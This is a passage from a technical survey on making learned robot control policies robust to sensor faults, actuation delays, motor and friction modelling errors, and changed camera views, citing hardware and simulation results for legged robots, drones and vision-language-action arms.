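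The monitor contains a simple model that predicts each of the policy's joint commands as a regular gait plus a separate contribution from each sensor. When the corrections to the gait become abnormal, the monitor attributes the fault to the sensor that contributes most to the abnormal part. If that sensor's reading normally varies over a stride, the monitor substitutes the usual reading for that point in the stride. For most other sensors, it estimates a constant bias and subtracts it.

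The main test used 20 faults, including offsets and stuck readings. Ziegler and colleagues tested each fault from 16 starting conditions, with and without a sudden push, for a total of 640 episodes. The agent walked successfully if it stayed upright for 20 seconds at close to the commanded speed.

| Repair | Episodes with successful walking |
|---|---|
| None | 259 of 640 |
| Monitor diagnoses the fault during the episode | 382 of 640 |
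| Monitor diagnoses the fault from 16 earlier episodes | 429 of 640 |
| Same repair, with the faulty sensor known | 451 of 640 |

The gain is partly due to how the team chose the faults. Nine of the 20 came from a group the team had selected because an early version of the method did well on it. The share of episodes with successful walking rose from 32% to 76% for these nine faults and from 47% to 60% for the other eleven. The result for the eleven is a better guide to performance on new faults.

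Every fault began at the first step, but the version of the monitor that ran during the episode could not act until 5.5 seconds had passed. It raised no alarm in 64 episodes without a fault. A simpler detector that counted unusual readings never raised an alarm, even when the robot could not walk.

The bias repair averages the sensor's error over roughly the last 100 steps, or two seconds, so it depends on the fault staying the same. If the error changed at every step, as the state-adversarial MDP allows, this average would be little help in correcting the next reading.

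Retraining after the fault is slower and also requires the fault to persist. Schoepp and colleagues let their simulated arm continue learning with its shoulder sensor stuck. Both learning algorithms they tried recovered nearly normal performance within minutes of simulated practice. Both worked best when training restarted with a new policy, presumably because the old one had learned to rely on the broken sensor. The experiment assumes that something else has already detected the fault and that the robot can practise safely.

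### Failures with a shared cause

A second sensor helps most when the two rarely fail together. Suppose each of two sensors fails in 1 of every 1,000 missions. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail in 1 of every 1,000,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, such as a loose connector, that disables both. With p for the failure probability of one sensor and c for the shared fraction,

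P(both fail) = cp + ((1 − c)p)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081,

or about 1 in 10,000 missions. The common-cause fault makes a double failure 100 times as likely. A third sensor on the same connector would hardly help, because the first term would stay the same. Giving each sensor its own connector would remove that term.

If the worst-case set includes an environment in which both sensors are dead from the start, the guarantee may fall to zero for every policy, as it did for the arm with joint 1 locked. If the set leaves out double failures, the guarantee doesn't cover them. The designer can instead include a double failure as a rare event in every environment and let its probability vary, for example from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 5,000 missions. Double failures then lower the guaranteed success rate by at most 0.02 percentage points. If a double failure could injure someone, a large penalty for it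 would make the policy more careful.

Most of the experiments above provide little evidence about faults with a shared cause. At any one time, Suh and colleagues disabled only one camera, Sawada and Kasahara corrupted only one type of reading, and the tests in *PROOF* applied only one kind of corruption to the depth image. Ziegler and colleagues list simultaneous faults as future work.

*Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) comes closest to testing a common-cause fault. In simulation, it corrupts the scene and wrist images together, because a disturbance such as a change in lighting reaches every camera. It runs 200 episodes for each of five kinds of corruption, all of which begin partway through the task and last until the end. But proprioception stays intact, and the real-robot test covers only one camera.

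Proprioception matters a great deal when a camera fails. On the WidowX arm, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials when the scene camera's image was black and five of ten when it was frozen. A version trained without proprioception failed all 20 trials. Because that version never had proprioception, the comparison does not show what happens when a robot loses both a camera and its joint sensors during a task.

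One event can corrupt many sensor readings, as happened on the sixth flight of NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity in May 2021. *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the helicopter's chief pilot, Håvard Grip, reports that the system delivering navigation camera images lost one image about 54 seconds into the flight, and every later image arrived with the wrong timestamp. The navigation software compared each image with where it expected the helicopter to be at the stamped time, so it kept making false corrections, and the helicopter tilted back and forth by more than 20 degrees. It still landed safely within about 5 metres of its target, which Grip credited to the controller's stability margin and an earlier decision to ignore camera images during the final descent.

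The flight shows that a brief glitch can cause a lasting fault. Tests that black out or freeze a camera would not have reproduced that fault, because the camera kept delivering good, current images. Engineers designed Ingenuity's controller by conventional methods, so the flight is not evidence about how a learned policy would respond.

### Hidden fault modes

A better model treats the fault as a hidden part of the environment. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, study a finite list of POMDPs with the same states, actions and possible observations. The transition function Tᵢ, observation function Oᵢ and reward function Rᵢ can differ from one environment to another. The adversary picks one environment at the start and cannot change it, and the goal is

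max over π of min over i of R(π, Mᵢ),

where Mᵢ is the i-th POMDP and π may use memory. One environment could have a healthy sensor, another a biased one and a third a frozen one. The docking robot's test at the wall is useful in this model, because the bias at the plug has to match the bias at the wall.

A common-cause fault is another entry in the list, with an observation function that corrupts several sensors together. The list can grow quickly if the designer includes every combination. The monitor on the Go2 distinguishes 34 groups of sensor readings, so five kinds of fault per group would give 170 single faults and 14,025 pairs. Listing only known shared causes, such as a connector or a power supply, keeps the number manageable but leaves out causes that nobody has thought of.

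Bovy and colleagues use the hidden-environment POMDP described earlier to solve the problem, but let the adversary choose the starting probabilities. They also prove that any such list can be rewritten so that only the transitions and rewards differ. For instance, the designer could make the latest reading part of the state, so that a sensor fault becomes a change in how the state evolves. A set of transition functions can therefore include sensor faults, but only if the agent cannot see the whole state.

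*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with lists of environments that all share one observation function. A designer would have to rewrite a sensor fault as a change in transitions before using such a method.

Other robust POMDPs use continuous sets instead of a list. Bovy and colleagues note that algorithms for these models usually assume convex, rectangular sets and let the adversary choose again at every step, which makes the algorithms too cautious for a lasting fault. *Distributionally Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process with Moment-based Ambiguity* (2019) assumes that the agent learns the true transition and observation probabilities at the end of each step. For a sensor fault, this would mean that the robot soon learns exactly how its sensor is failing.

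The main drawback of all these models is the computation they require. No algorithm can find the optimal policy for every POMDP with an unlimited horizon, and the optimal policy may need unlimited memory. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) therefore considers only finite-state controllers, which have a fixed number of memory states and move between them as observations arrive. The resulting policy may be worse than the optimal one, but its worst case over the list is much easier to calculate.

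A designer can also start from a finished policy and ask how much sensor error it can tolerate. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) look for the largest deviation δ from the nominal observation model at which the policy's worst-case return stays above a chosen threshold. Since increasing δ cannot raise the worst-case return, their algorithm can find the limit by bisection. This suits designers who cannot predict how badly a sensor will degrade.

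Kraske and colleagues call a deviation "sticky" if it depends only on the state and action and stays the same throughout, like a lasting sensor fault. A "non-sticky" deviation may also depend on everything that has happened so far. The non-sticky version takes polynomial time, while their algorithm for the sticky version may take exponential time. As with rectangular sets, the less realistic version is therefore easier to compute. The non-sticky calculation still gives a safe estimate, since a policy that tolerates a given δ in the non-sticky version also tolerates it in the sticky one.

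Their controllers have no instructions for observations that are impossible in the nominal model. If that model never produces a black image, the designer has to add that observation, and decide how the robot should respond to it, before the analysis can cover a camera blackout.

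## Delays, motors and contact in transfers to real robots

Motors respond late, lose torque at high speed and get hot. Most simulators leave out some of these effects, so a robot can fail outside the simulator even when all its parts work. To find out which effects matter, engineers train policies that differ in a single modelled effect and compare them on the real robot.

In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), Tan and colleagues used simulation to teach a small four-legged robot to trot and gallop. They gave the simulator a better motor model and a realistic delay, and varied its physical parameters. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2018), Peng and colleagues trained an arm to push a puck, using randomized dynamics and a policy with memory. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), Hwangbo and colleagues introduced the actuator network,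 a neural network that predicts a joint's torque from its recent motion. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), Xie and colleagues found that a four-legged robot could walk without randomized dynamics. Later hardware tests showed more specifically what a simulator has to include.

### Why a delay breaks the model

Suppose a policy issues 50 commands a second and each command takes 40 milliseconds, or two steps, to reach the motors. If F is the robot's kernel without the delay, its next state follows

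sₜ₊₁ ~ F(· | sₜ, aₜ₋₂).

The next state depends on the action taken two steps earlier, which the state description omits. The same state and action can therefore lead to different results, and no single kernel P(s′ | s, a) describes the robot.

For example, suppose a robot is 1 cm short of a mark on its charging dock, and each command tells it how far to move. Without a delay, it could command a 1 cm move and arrive in one step. With the delay, it sees no movement for two steps, repeats the command each time and overshoots. The table gives its position in centimetres relative to the mark.

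| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands the remaining distance | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| First subtracts the commands on their way | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first policy's swings keep growing. The second policy has the information it needs because its state includes the recent actions:

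xₜ = (sₜ, aₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₂).

The next augmented state, (sₜ₊₁, aₜ, aₜ₋₁), depends only on xₜ and aₜ, so the problem is an MDP again. Augmenting the state also works when observations arrive late, since an old state and the commands issued since then are enough to predict the current state.

Adding recent commands to the state enlarges a table much more than it enlarges a neural network's input. A table with 1,000 states and 10 actions grows to 100,000 states for a two-step delay and 100 million for a five-step delay. A neural network that controls 12 joints needs only 24 more inputs for a two-step delay. If the delay varies, the state must hold enough commands for the longest delay, and it may not show which of them have taken effect. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) uses this approach for a small humanoid called BRUCE.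 The policy runs at 50 steps a second, trains with delays of zero to two steps and receives a history of observations that include its previous actions.

A policy without memory can also reach the mark by commanding a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. It settles as long as that fraction is below about 0.62, but it takes longer to arrive.

### Covering the delay with a rectangular set

A designer might hope to avoid the larger state by using a wide enough rectangular set. To cover the delay, the set must allow for any action b that the robot may have chosen two steps earlier:

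U(s, a) = { F(· | s, b) : b is any available action }.

An adversary that picks again at every step can then reproduce the delay by choosing b = aₜ₋₂, so the guarantee holds for the delayed robot. But U(s, a) is the same for every a, so the current action has no guaranteed effect on the next state. If rewards depend only on the states, the robust update gives every action the same value. In the worst case, the docking robot moves away from the mark whatever it commands. If the reward also penalizes energy use, the robust policy always chooses the action that uses the least energy, which probably means standing still.

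This set equals the action-robust set described earlier with α = 1. The delayed robot is far more predictable than the set implies, because all its commands take effect in order, two steps late.

The designer can narrow the set by limiting how fast commands change. If each command differs from the previous one by at most δ, the command taking effect is within 2δ of the current one, and U(s, a) only has to include values of b in that range. With a limit of 0.05 radians per step, the error in a joint command is at most 0.1 radians. The limit also makes the robot react more slowly to a slip, and the limiter has to store the previous command. Training rewards for walking robots often penalize rapid changes in commands, which probably helps the robots tolerate short delays.

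### Delays on real robots

Many measured delays are shorter than 40 milliseconds. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, estimated a delay of 7.5 ms for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. *Booster Gym* (2025) measured 9 to 12 ms on a humanoid, and *Fingers as Legs* (2026) measured about 19 ms on a robot hand that walks on its fingertips. At 50 control steps a second, a 19 ms delay lasts almost a full step.

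A one-step delay can be enough to cause problems on a real robot. In *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* (2025), a humanoid jittered on hardware unless its training included a delay. Random delays made training difficult, so the researchers used a constant one-step delay in half of the simulated environments, which prevented the jitter.

The robot arm in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) receives ten commands a second. It moved smoothly with a delay of about 40 ms between camera and command, although its training had not varied the delay. When the researchers raised the time for computing an action from 5 to 60 ms, the total delay rose to about 95 ms, nearly a full 100 ms step, and the arm jittered and performed much worse.

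Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, found that varying the delay during training made little difference for a drone that flies through tilted gaps with 5 cm to spare. In tests with physical gaps, the drone succeeded in 29 of 30 flights at roll angles up to 60 degrees and 27 of 30 at steeper ones. To compare training with and without varied delay, they flew the real drone but gave it computer-generated images of the gap, which avoided frequent crashes. The delay averaged about 20 ms, which they think was short enough for the drone to correct errors in time.

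Policies that plan several commands at once can also repeat movements that the arm has already made, as they did in simulations for *Homeward* (2026) when they planned from observations a quarter of a second old. Memory can make even long delays manageable. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026) combines a policy with a recurrent network and tests it on a real arm with delays of 90 to 290 ms. The average tracking error was 4.5 cm, compared with 3.7 cm in simulation.

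### Motors that fall short of their commands

Many simulators treat a motor as a perfect source of torque. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real motors have dead zones and response times, and that manufacturers often add filters and safety limits that engineers cannot inspect.

Bjelonic and colleagues made the most direct hardware comparison of motor models. They trained three policies for ANYmal with the same rewards and no randomized dynamics. The policy trained without a motor model lost control about three seconds into a forward walk, and a crane had to catch the robot. The policies trained with an actuator network or a fitted motor model both walked steadily at about 0.85 m/s, somewhat below the commanded 1 m/s. The policy trained without a motor model could still turn on command, so a test of turning alone would not have revealed the problem. They do not report the number of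 trials.

To fit their model, Bjelonic and colleagues hung the robot in the air and recorded how its joints moved for about 20 seconds. They then searched for the parameter values that made the simulated joints follow the recorded ones most closely. The model has four parameters per joint (inertia, damping, friction and a position offset) and one delay for the whole robot, which makes 49 parameters for 12 joints.

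Friction inside a robot's joints can determine whether it walks at all. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies a six-legged robot with waterproof joints. Static friction is the resistance a joint must overcome before it starts to move. In this robot's lower leg joints, it was about 1% of the maximum torque, more than seven times the share in a common four-legged robot.

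| Training | Flat floor | Stairs |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized dynamics without static friction | Walked backwards, fell when walking forwards | Not reported |
| Actuator network | Walked forwards unsteadily | Failed |
| Randomized dynamics with static friction | Walked stably | Succeeded |

The first policy had trained with motor strengths from 0.8 to 1.2 times the normal value. Varying motor strength did not substitute for simulating static friction, probably because a weaker motor reduces every torque by the same fraction, while static friction cancels small torques completely. The actuator network had learned only from backward walking on a flat floor, which may explain why it failed on stairs. Hu and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran, but the differences between the policies were large.

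They also tested the policies in a second simulator, where the policy trained without static friction did best. This test is a poor check on the effect of static friction, because both simulators may leave it out. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports a similar dependence on joint friction in a two-legged robot, which collapsed at startup if the simulator had not modelled that friction accurately.

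At high speed, the limit on torque matters more. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply, so less voltage is left to produce torque. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, allowed only combinations of current i and motor speed ω that satisfy

(Ri + Nψω)² + (NLωi)² ≤ V²,

where V is the available voltage and R, N, ψ and L are constants of the motor. Torque is roughly proportional to i. Simpler models leave out the second term and therefore allow too much torque at high speed.

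In a simulator with realistic motor limits, a policy trained without the speed-dependent limit reached 11.0 m/s, one trained with the simpler limit reached 11.7 m/s, and one trained with the full limit reached 12.4 m/s. The first policy had learned to rely on torque that the motors could not deliver. With the full method, the real robot reached 11.65 m/s outdoors. Tao and colleagues compared the motor models only in simulation, so we do not know how fast the other two policies would have run on hardware.

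Unlike a delay, joint friction and torque limits can be described well by an ordinary kernel, because a robot's state usually includes its joint speeds. A set of kernels can therefore include both effects, but the failed policies trained on sets that were missing the right kernels.

### Slack gears and hot motors

Backlash is the slack between gear teeth. When a motor reverses, it turns slightly before the joint moves. The joint's next position therefore depends on which side of the slack the teeth are on, and as with a delay, this information is usually missing from the state. Policies for the BRUCE robot that trained without backlash tended to fail when it tipped backwards. With backlash in the simulator, the robot lifted its foot and stepped earlier. The reported comparison is only qualitative. *Learning Whole-Body Control for a Salamander Robot* (2026) found that a simulator without backlash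 overestimated how high the robot lifted its front feet.

Heat builds up much more slowly. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two controllers at 1 m/s. Under the manufacturer's controller, the hottest motor reached 84 °C after 34 minutes and the robot shut down. Under a learned policy, the temperature levelled off at about 60 °C. Motor temperature depends on the robot's behaviour, so an adversary that sets the temperature independently of that behaviour would model this failure poorly.

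Adding temperature to the state solves only part of the problem. At γ = 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a shutdown five minutes away has a weight of about 10⁻⁶⁵ in the return, so ordinary training does not teach a policy to avoid it. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, therefore penalize the temperature at which the motors would eventually settle, which they can calculate from the torques and joint speeds in a single gait cycle. The policy learns to spread the heat among its motors without measuring their temperatures.

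A policy that always protects its motors can be too cautious. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026), the robot kept to conservative postures even when its motors were cool, which made steep slopes and stairs harder. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (Wan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a second policy that corrects the first according to the motors' thermal state. Carrying a 3 kg load, the real robot walked for more than 13 minutes with both policies, while the first policy alone overheated the motors in about five.

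### Contact with floors and cables

Hardware evidence on contact is weaker because engineers can seldom change the contact model without changing other things too. *AGILE* (2026), which describes a workflow for training humanoids, lists errors in motor and contact models among the main causes of failure during development, but it does not separate their effects on hardware.

The robot BRUCE stepped in place on foam, synthetic grass and smooth concrete, but its foot sometimes bounced too much, especially on hard concrete. In training, the foot's contact points were shifted by a few millimetres and the ground height was varied, but neither change simulates a harder floor. The researchers recommend also modelling and varying contact stiffness.

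Bjelonic and colleagues fitted their motor models with the robots' feet off the ground, and the policies still worked on the floor. This suggests that a walking robot may not need an accurate contact model. However, they also varied ground friction, terrain and pushes during training, so some of the protection against contact errors came from a wider uncertainty set.

*SILO* (2026) tested a robot arm on cable routing, which involves frequent contact. With no variation in the simulated cable's state, the real arm succeeded in 5 of 20 trials. Variation of 10 cm made no difference, 20 cm gave 8 successes and 40 cm gave 15. The rise from 5 to 15 is unlikely to be due to chance. The best policy failed only when the cable entered at extreme angles. Wider variation gave the arm practice with more cable positions, but this test does not show whether the simulated contact forces were accurate.

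### Better models or wider sets

Aljalbout and colleagues divide remedies into those that reduce the reality gap, such as better motor models, and those that help a policy overcome it, such as wider uncertainty sets. They recommend reducing the gap as far as possible, training the policy to handle what remains, and adjusting the simulator after tests on the real robot.

The argument for better models is that a policy doesn't have to give up performance to handle dynamics that no real robot has. With fitted motor models and no randomized dynamics in training, the ANYmal robot walked with straighter knees and used 32% less energy per unit of weight and distance than in earlier tests with an actuator network. But the earlier tests used an older version of the robot in warmer weather, so the new training method may not account for the whole saving.

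Fitted models can also omit physical limits of the real robot. In simulation, ANYmal ran at about 4 m/s, but the real robot reached only about 3 m/s because its battery could not supply enough current, a limit for which the fitted model had no parameter. Bjelonic and colleagues also warn that temperature and ageing change the fitted values. A model fitted to a new robot on a cool day may be wrong a year later, and wider uncertainty sets can prepare a policy for these changes.

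Hu and colleagues found that a wide friction range can also help a robot learn. When they trained with the measured static friction alone, the simulated robot never learned to move, because friction cancelled its early, random commands. They then varied the friction from zero to 1.2 times its measured value, and the easier settings let the robot learn. A method that always trains on the worst friction could lose this benefit. Hu and colleagues hoped the range would also cover wear, but they did not test a worn robot.

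Wide sets can also help with effects that nobody has modelled. When Wu and colleagues trained without random pushes or without random variation in the drone's response, a camera-based policy succeeded much less often at tilts of 60 and 80 degrees. A policy that received the drone's exact position and speed was barely affected. The value of a wide set therefore depends on how much the policy can observe and how inaccurate the simulator is.

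Measurement and a wider set work well together. Hu and colleagues learned only by measuring that static friction belonged in the set, and Bjelonic and colleagues still varied the ground. It seems sensible to measure what stays the same, such as a motor's inertia or a fixed delay, and to widen the set for what changes between robots, floors and days. Handling a varying delay requires both a range of delays in training and recent actions in the state, because widening the set of kernels does not give the policy a memory of those actions.

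Engineers can also change the robot to match the simulator more closely. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) adds a low-level controller that makes the real motors behave like the simulated ones. Transfer also depends on the kind of command the policy gives. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested several kinds on a real arm, with 12 trials for each. Policies that commanded joint velocities or small changes in joint position succeeded in every trial. One that commanded the hand in Cartesian coordinates succeeded in five, and one that commanded the hand's velocity did worse.

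Engineers cannot use any of these remedies to choose which of several trained policies to deploy. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, argue that neither closer matching nor wider coverage guarantees good performance on the real robot. They rank finished policies by their worst average score over a set of state distributions close in KL divergence to the one seen in simulation. They report that this ranking predicts performance on a real humanoid better than the simulator's scores do. Their proof is less convincing because it assumes that moving to the worst case always reduces variance, but raising a failure rate from 1% to 20%, for example, increases the variance from about 0.01 to 0.16. The distributions also exclude any state that the policy never reaches in simulation, so the ranking can miss failures that occur only in such states.

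## Changed scenes and cameras

If someone bumps the camera that watches a robot arm, the arm and the objects on the table behave exactly as before, but the arm may start to miss what it reaches for. New lighting, a different tablecloth or extra clutter can also defeat a policy that chooses its actions from images. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, write the image as

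z = h(s, c),

where s is the physical state and c describes the camera's placement. If c also includes lighting and textures, a purely visual shift changes c and nothing else. The observation function O is then different and the transition kernel P is the same, as with a broken sensor. But the camera still works, and the new image usually contains enough information for the task. The policy fails because it learned to infer positions from images taken under one value of c.

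*Homeward* measured the resulting errors in simulation. After a change of camera, the first movement a VLA planned was only 1 to 4 degrees off in direction, but its length was wrong by 17% to 28%. Redrawing the image from the original viewpoint, with the simulator's exact geometry, reduced the length error to between 3% and 10%.

Some scene changes affect more than appearance. An unfamiliar bottle may be heavier or more slippery, which changes P. Moving a cup, or starting the arm in a different pose, changes neither function but puts the robot in a state its training may not have covered. A policy trained by imitating demonstrations is reliable only near the states in those demonstrations.

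### Why pixel distances fit badly

The state-adversarial MDP described earlier lets the adversary replace a reading with any other reading inside a ball. For images, the ball usually limits the difference in pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. Making the whole image 10 levels brighter moves it a Euclidean distance of 10 × √150,528, or about 3,880. If the image contains a cup of 20 by 20 pixels (1,200 numbers) that differs from the table by 100 levels, painting over the cup in the table's colour moves the image only 100 × √1,200, or about 3,460. A Euclidean ball that includes the slightly brighter image therefore also includes an image with no cup.

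The same is true of real photographs. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows two changes to a photograph of a tennis ball. The change at a distance of 24.3 is almost invisible, while a slightly smaller one, at 23.2, removes the ball.

Limiting how much each pixel can change does not solve the problem. A limit of 10 levels allows the brighter image and stops the adversary from erasing the cup. But if the camera turns slightly, the edge of the cup moves by a pixel and the values there change by 100. Allowing that turn requires a limit of 100, which again lets the adversary erase the cup.

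A policy can also fail on an image that differs little from the original view in pixel distance. In one simulated episode from *Homeward*, the policy succeeded with the image from a moved camera but failed after software corrected that image to within 7 grey levels of the original view on average. The failure was apparently because the correction left a warped second copy of the arm and blurred some small objects. Uncorrected images in that study typically differed from the original by 32 to 55 levels.

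Training for the wrong uncertainty set may even be harmful. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a finding that blur, rotation and changes in brightness and contrast harmed policies more than adversarial pixel noise did, and that policies given certified adversarial training were more vulnerable to these natural changes.

### Which changes cost the most

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one thing at a time in the simulated LIBERO tasks and tested ten VLAs. The models succeeded in 91% of the unchanged tasks on average. The table gives the drop in success rate, in percentage points, for each kind of change.

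| Change | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 19 and 91 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 45 and 88 |
| Image noise and blur | 40 | 10 and 70 |
| Object layout | 30 | 15 and 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 and 72 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 and 50 |
| Background textures | 23 | 3 and 65 |

The order depends partly on how large the changes were. Some cameras moved to twice their normal distance or 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, much further than an accidental bump would move them. In *VLA-ZO* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 86% of simulated trials after a small viewpoint change, 51% after a medium one and 7% after a large one.

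*Homeward* also reports an error in the benchmark's software. The program built each instruction from the name of the test file, so the models received meaningless extra text such as "view 0 0 100" after the task. With the correct instruction, π0's success on changed cameras rose from 14.8% to 68.0%. Success rose less for π0.5 (69.4% to 76.5%) and OpenVLA-OFT (58.2% to 62.5%). Correcting π0's result alone would lower the average camera loss from 62 to about 57 points. Changed cameras still greatly reduce success, but it is unclear whether they reduce it more than changed starting poses do. The same error may also have inflated other losses.

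Much of the variation between models comes from whether they use a wrist camera, which moves with the hand and so isn't affected when someone moves the scene camera. When the viewpoint changed, OpenVLA-OFT lost 37 points with a wrist camera and 79 without one. The wrist camera also helps when the lighting changes, probably because its close view changes less.

Fei and colleagues found that several models still performed well when extra objects were added but failed when the target object moved, which suggests that they had memorized positions. The small loss from reworded instructions is not reassuring either, because the models usually still went for the original object when the instruction named a different one in the same scene.

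Newer models have different weaknesses. The next table gives success rates from the final benchmark, which leaves out tasks that all or most of the tested models solved. The figures for Libra-VLA and VLA-JEPA come from *One View, One Action* (2026), and the last two columns come from *PLaW-VLA* (2026) and *Leap-VLA* (2026). It is unclear how many of these scores the faulty instructions affect.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | Libra-VLA | VLA-JEPA | PLaW-VLA | Leap-VLA |
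|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 56.4% | 68.9% | 63.3% | 41.5% | 77.2% |
| Starting pose | 31.9% | 48.8% | 67.1% | 73.5% | 68.4% |
| Image noise and blur | 75.8% | 86.3% | 66.3% | 55.2% | 82.6% |
| Lighting | 88.7% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 93.1% | 53.5% |
| Background textures | 93.3% | 93.4% | 93.6% | 93.6% | 55.6% |
| All seven changes | 69.6% | 79.5% | 78.0% | 72.7% | 69.2% |

Leap-VLA is the best of the five models with moved cameras and by far the worst with new lighting. A designer therefore can't use a general ranking of changes to identify which ones are dangerous for a given model. The uncertainty set should contain the scenes that are likely to occur, whether or not earlier models performed poorly in them.

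### More than 10,000 trials on a real robot

In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA-OFT entirely in simulation and ran more than 10,000 trials on a real two-armed robot with a single camera. They studied four factors: domain randomization, realistic images, realistic physics and further training by reinforcement learning. There were five tasks, such as ringing a bell and stacking two bowls, with 100 simulated demonstrations for each.

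Jin and colleagues tested every policy in a plain base scene, then changed the table's texture, the lighting or the objects to be handled, or added two to eight distracting objects. They made one kind of change at a time and repeated each test with the objects in different positions. Each policy ran 260 trials on four of the tasks and 520 on the fifth, placing a cup on a coaster. The results table pools the success rates over the five tasks.

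| Varied in training | Base scene | New background | New lighting | Distractors added | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 6% | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| Distractors | 13% | 6% | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| Lighting | 22% | 11% | 17% | 6% | 11% |
| Background | 23% | 17% | 17% | 8% | 14% |
| Camera position | 34% | 17% | 26% | 13% | 22% |
| Table height | 42% | 24% | 32% | 15% | 29% |
| All five | 51% | 38% | 45% | 25% | 41% |

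Varying the table height by up to 3 cm prepared the robot for new backgrounds, lighting and distractors better than varying those things did. Jin and colleagues suggest that spatial variation ties the policy's movements more closely to what it sees. Another likely reason is that the real table and camera were never exactly where the simulator placed them, so every trial contained a spatial error, even in the base scene. A training set with many kinds of lighting but only one table height therefore includes none of these real environments. Even 1 cm of variation in the camera's position helped considerably.

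Distractors hurt performance the most in these tests, although they barely affected several models in LIBERO-Plus. This is further evidence that a ranking of which changes hurt most on one robot or simulator may not apply to another.

To study realism, Jin and colleagues kept all five kinds of variation and changed the simulator. Averaged over the tasks, real-world success was 38% with the most realistic images, 30% with medium quality and 15% with low quality. They also trained policies with realistic images but absurd physics, with gravity at about 0.5% of its normal strength and almost no surface friction. These policies still succeeded in 30% of trials. Tasks such as ringing a bell probably need little from the physics except that the arm follows its commands. But success at hitting a block with a hammer fell from 12% to 3%. For most of these tasks, an uncertainty set that varies only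 the transition kernel would have left out the more important part of the gap.

Reinforcement learning raised average success from 5.6% to 33.4% even when the simulated scenes didn't vary, perhaps because the policy could practise recovering from its own mistakes. Varying the scenes raised it to 42.8%. A policy can therefore become more robust to new scenes without training on them, just as the ball-catching robot became more robust to noisy measurements without training on those.

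### Sets of possible images

A more realistic alternative to a pixel ball is the set of images that the same physical state could produce:

B(s) = { h(s, c) : c in C },

where C contains the plausible cameras, lights and textures. The robust problem is then

max over π of min over c in C of R(π, O_c),

where O_c is the observation function for c. If c stays fixed during an episode, this is a multi-environment POMDP like the one for sensor faults. If the adversary may pick c again at every step, the set also includes cameras that jump around the room.

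Several groups have built adversaries for this kind of problem. *LychSim* (2026) searches for the viewpoint around a simulated object at which an image-recognition model does worst. *Tex3D* (2026) and *Beyond the Patch* (2026) search for object surfaces that disrupt a robot's policy from many viewpoints. These surfaces are physically possible but would almost never occur by chance, so an uncertainty set that includes every texture is too cautious unless the designer expects sabotage. No published work seems to train a robot's policy against the worst case over a broad set of rendered scenes and give a guarantee for it.

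In practice, engineers use domain randomization over c. According to Jin and colleagues, this works only if every image the real robot may receive is possible under the training distribution. Even then, training for average performance gives no guarantee about the worst case.

Training can also redraw c at every frame instead of once per episode. Doing this for the background raised average real-world success from 15% to 21%, and doing it for the camera position raised it from 21% to 27%. It made little difference for lighting. Earlier sections favoured keeping parameters fixed for an episode, because a policy with memory can then learn what they are. Here the policy uses only the current image, and the right movement towards a cup does not depend on the tablecloth. Redrawing therefore does not harm the policy, and it provides many more images per demonstration.

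Some methods perturb the features that a network computes from an image instead of the image's pixels. In tests on five video games, *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the best perturbation size depended little on the number of visual distractors. The paper suggests choosing the size by how strongly the policy reacts to the perturbation. A size chosen this way can improve training, but it does not describe which scenes the robot will meet.

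### Wider training data and corrected images

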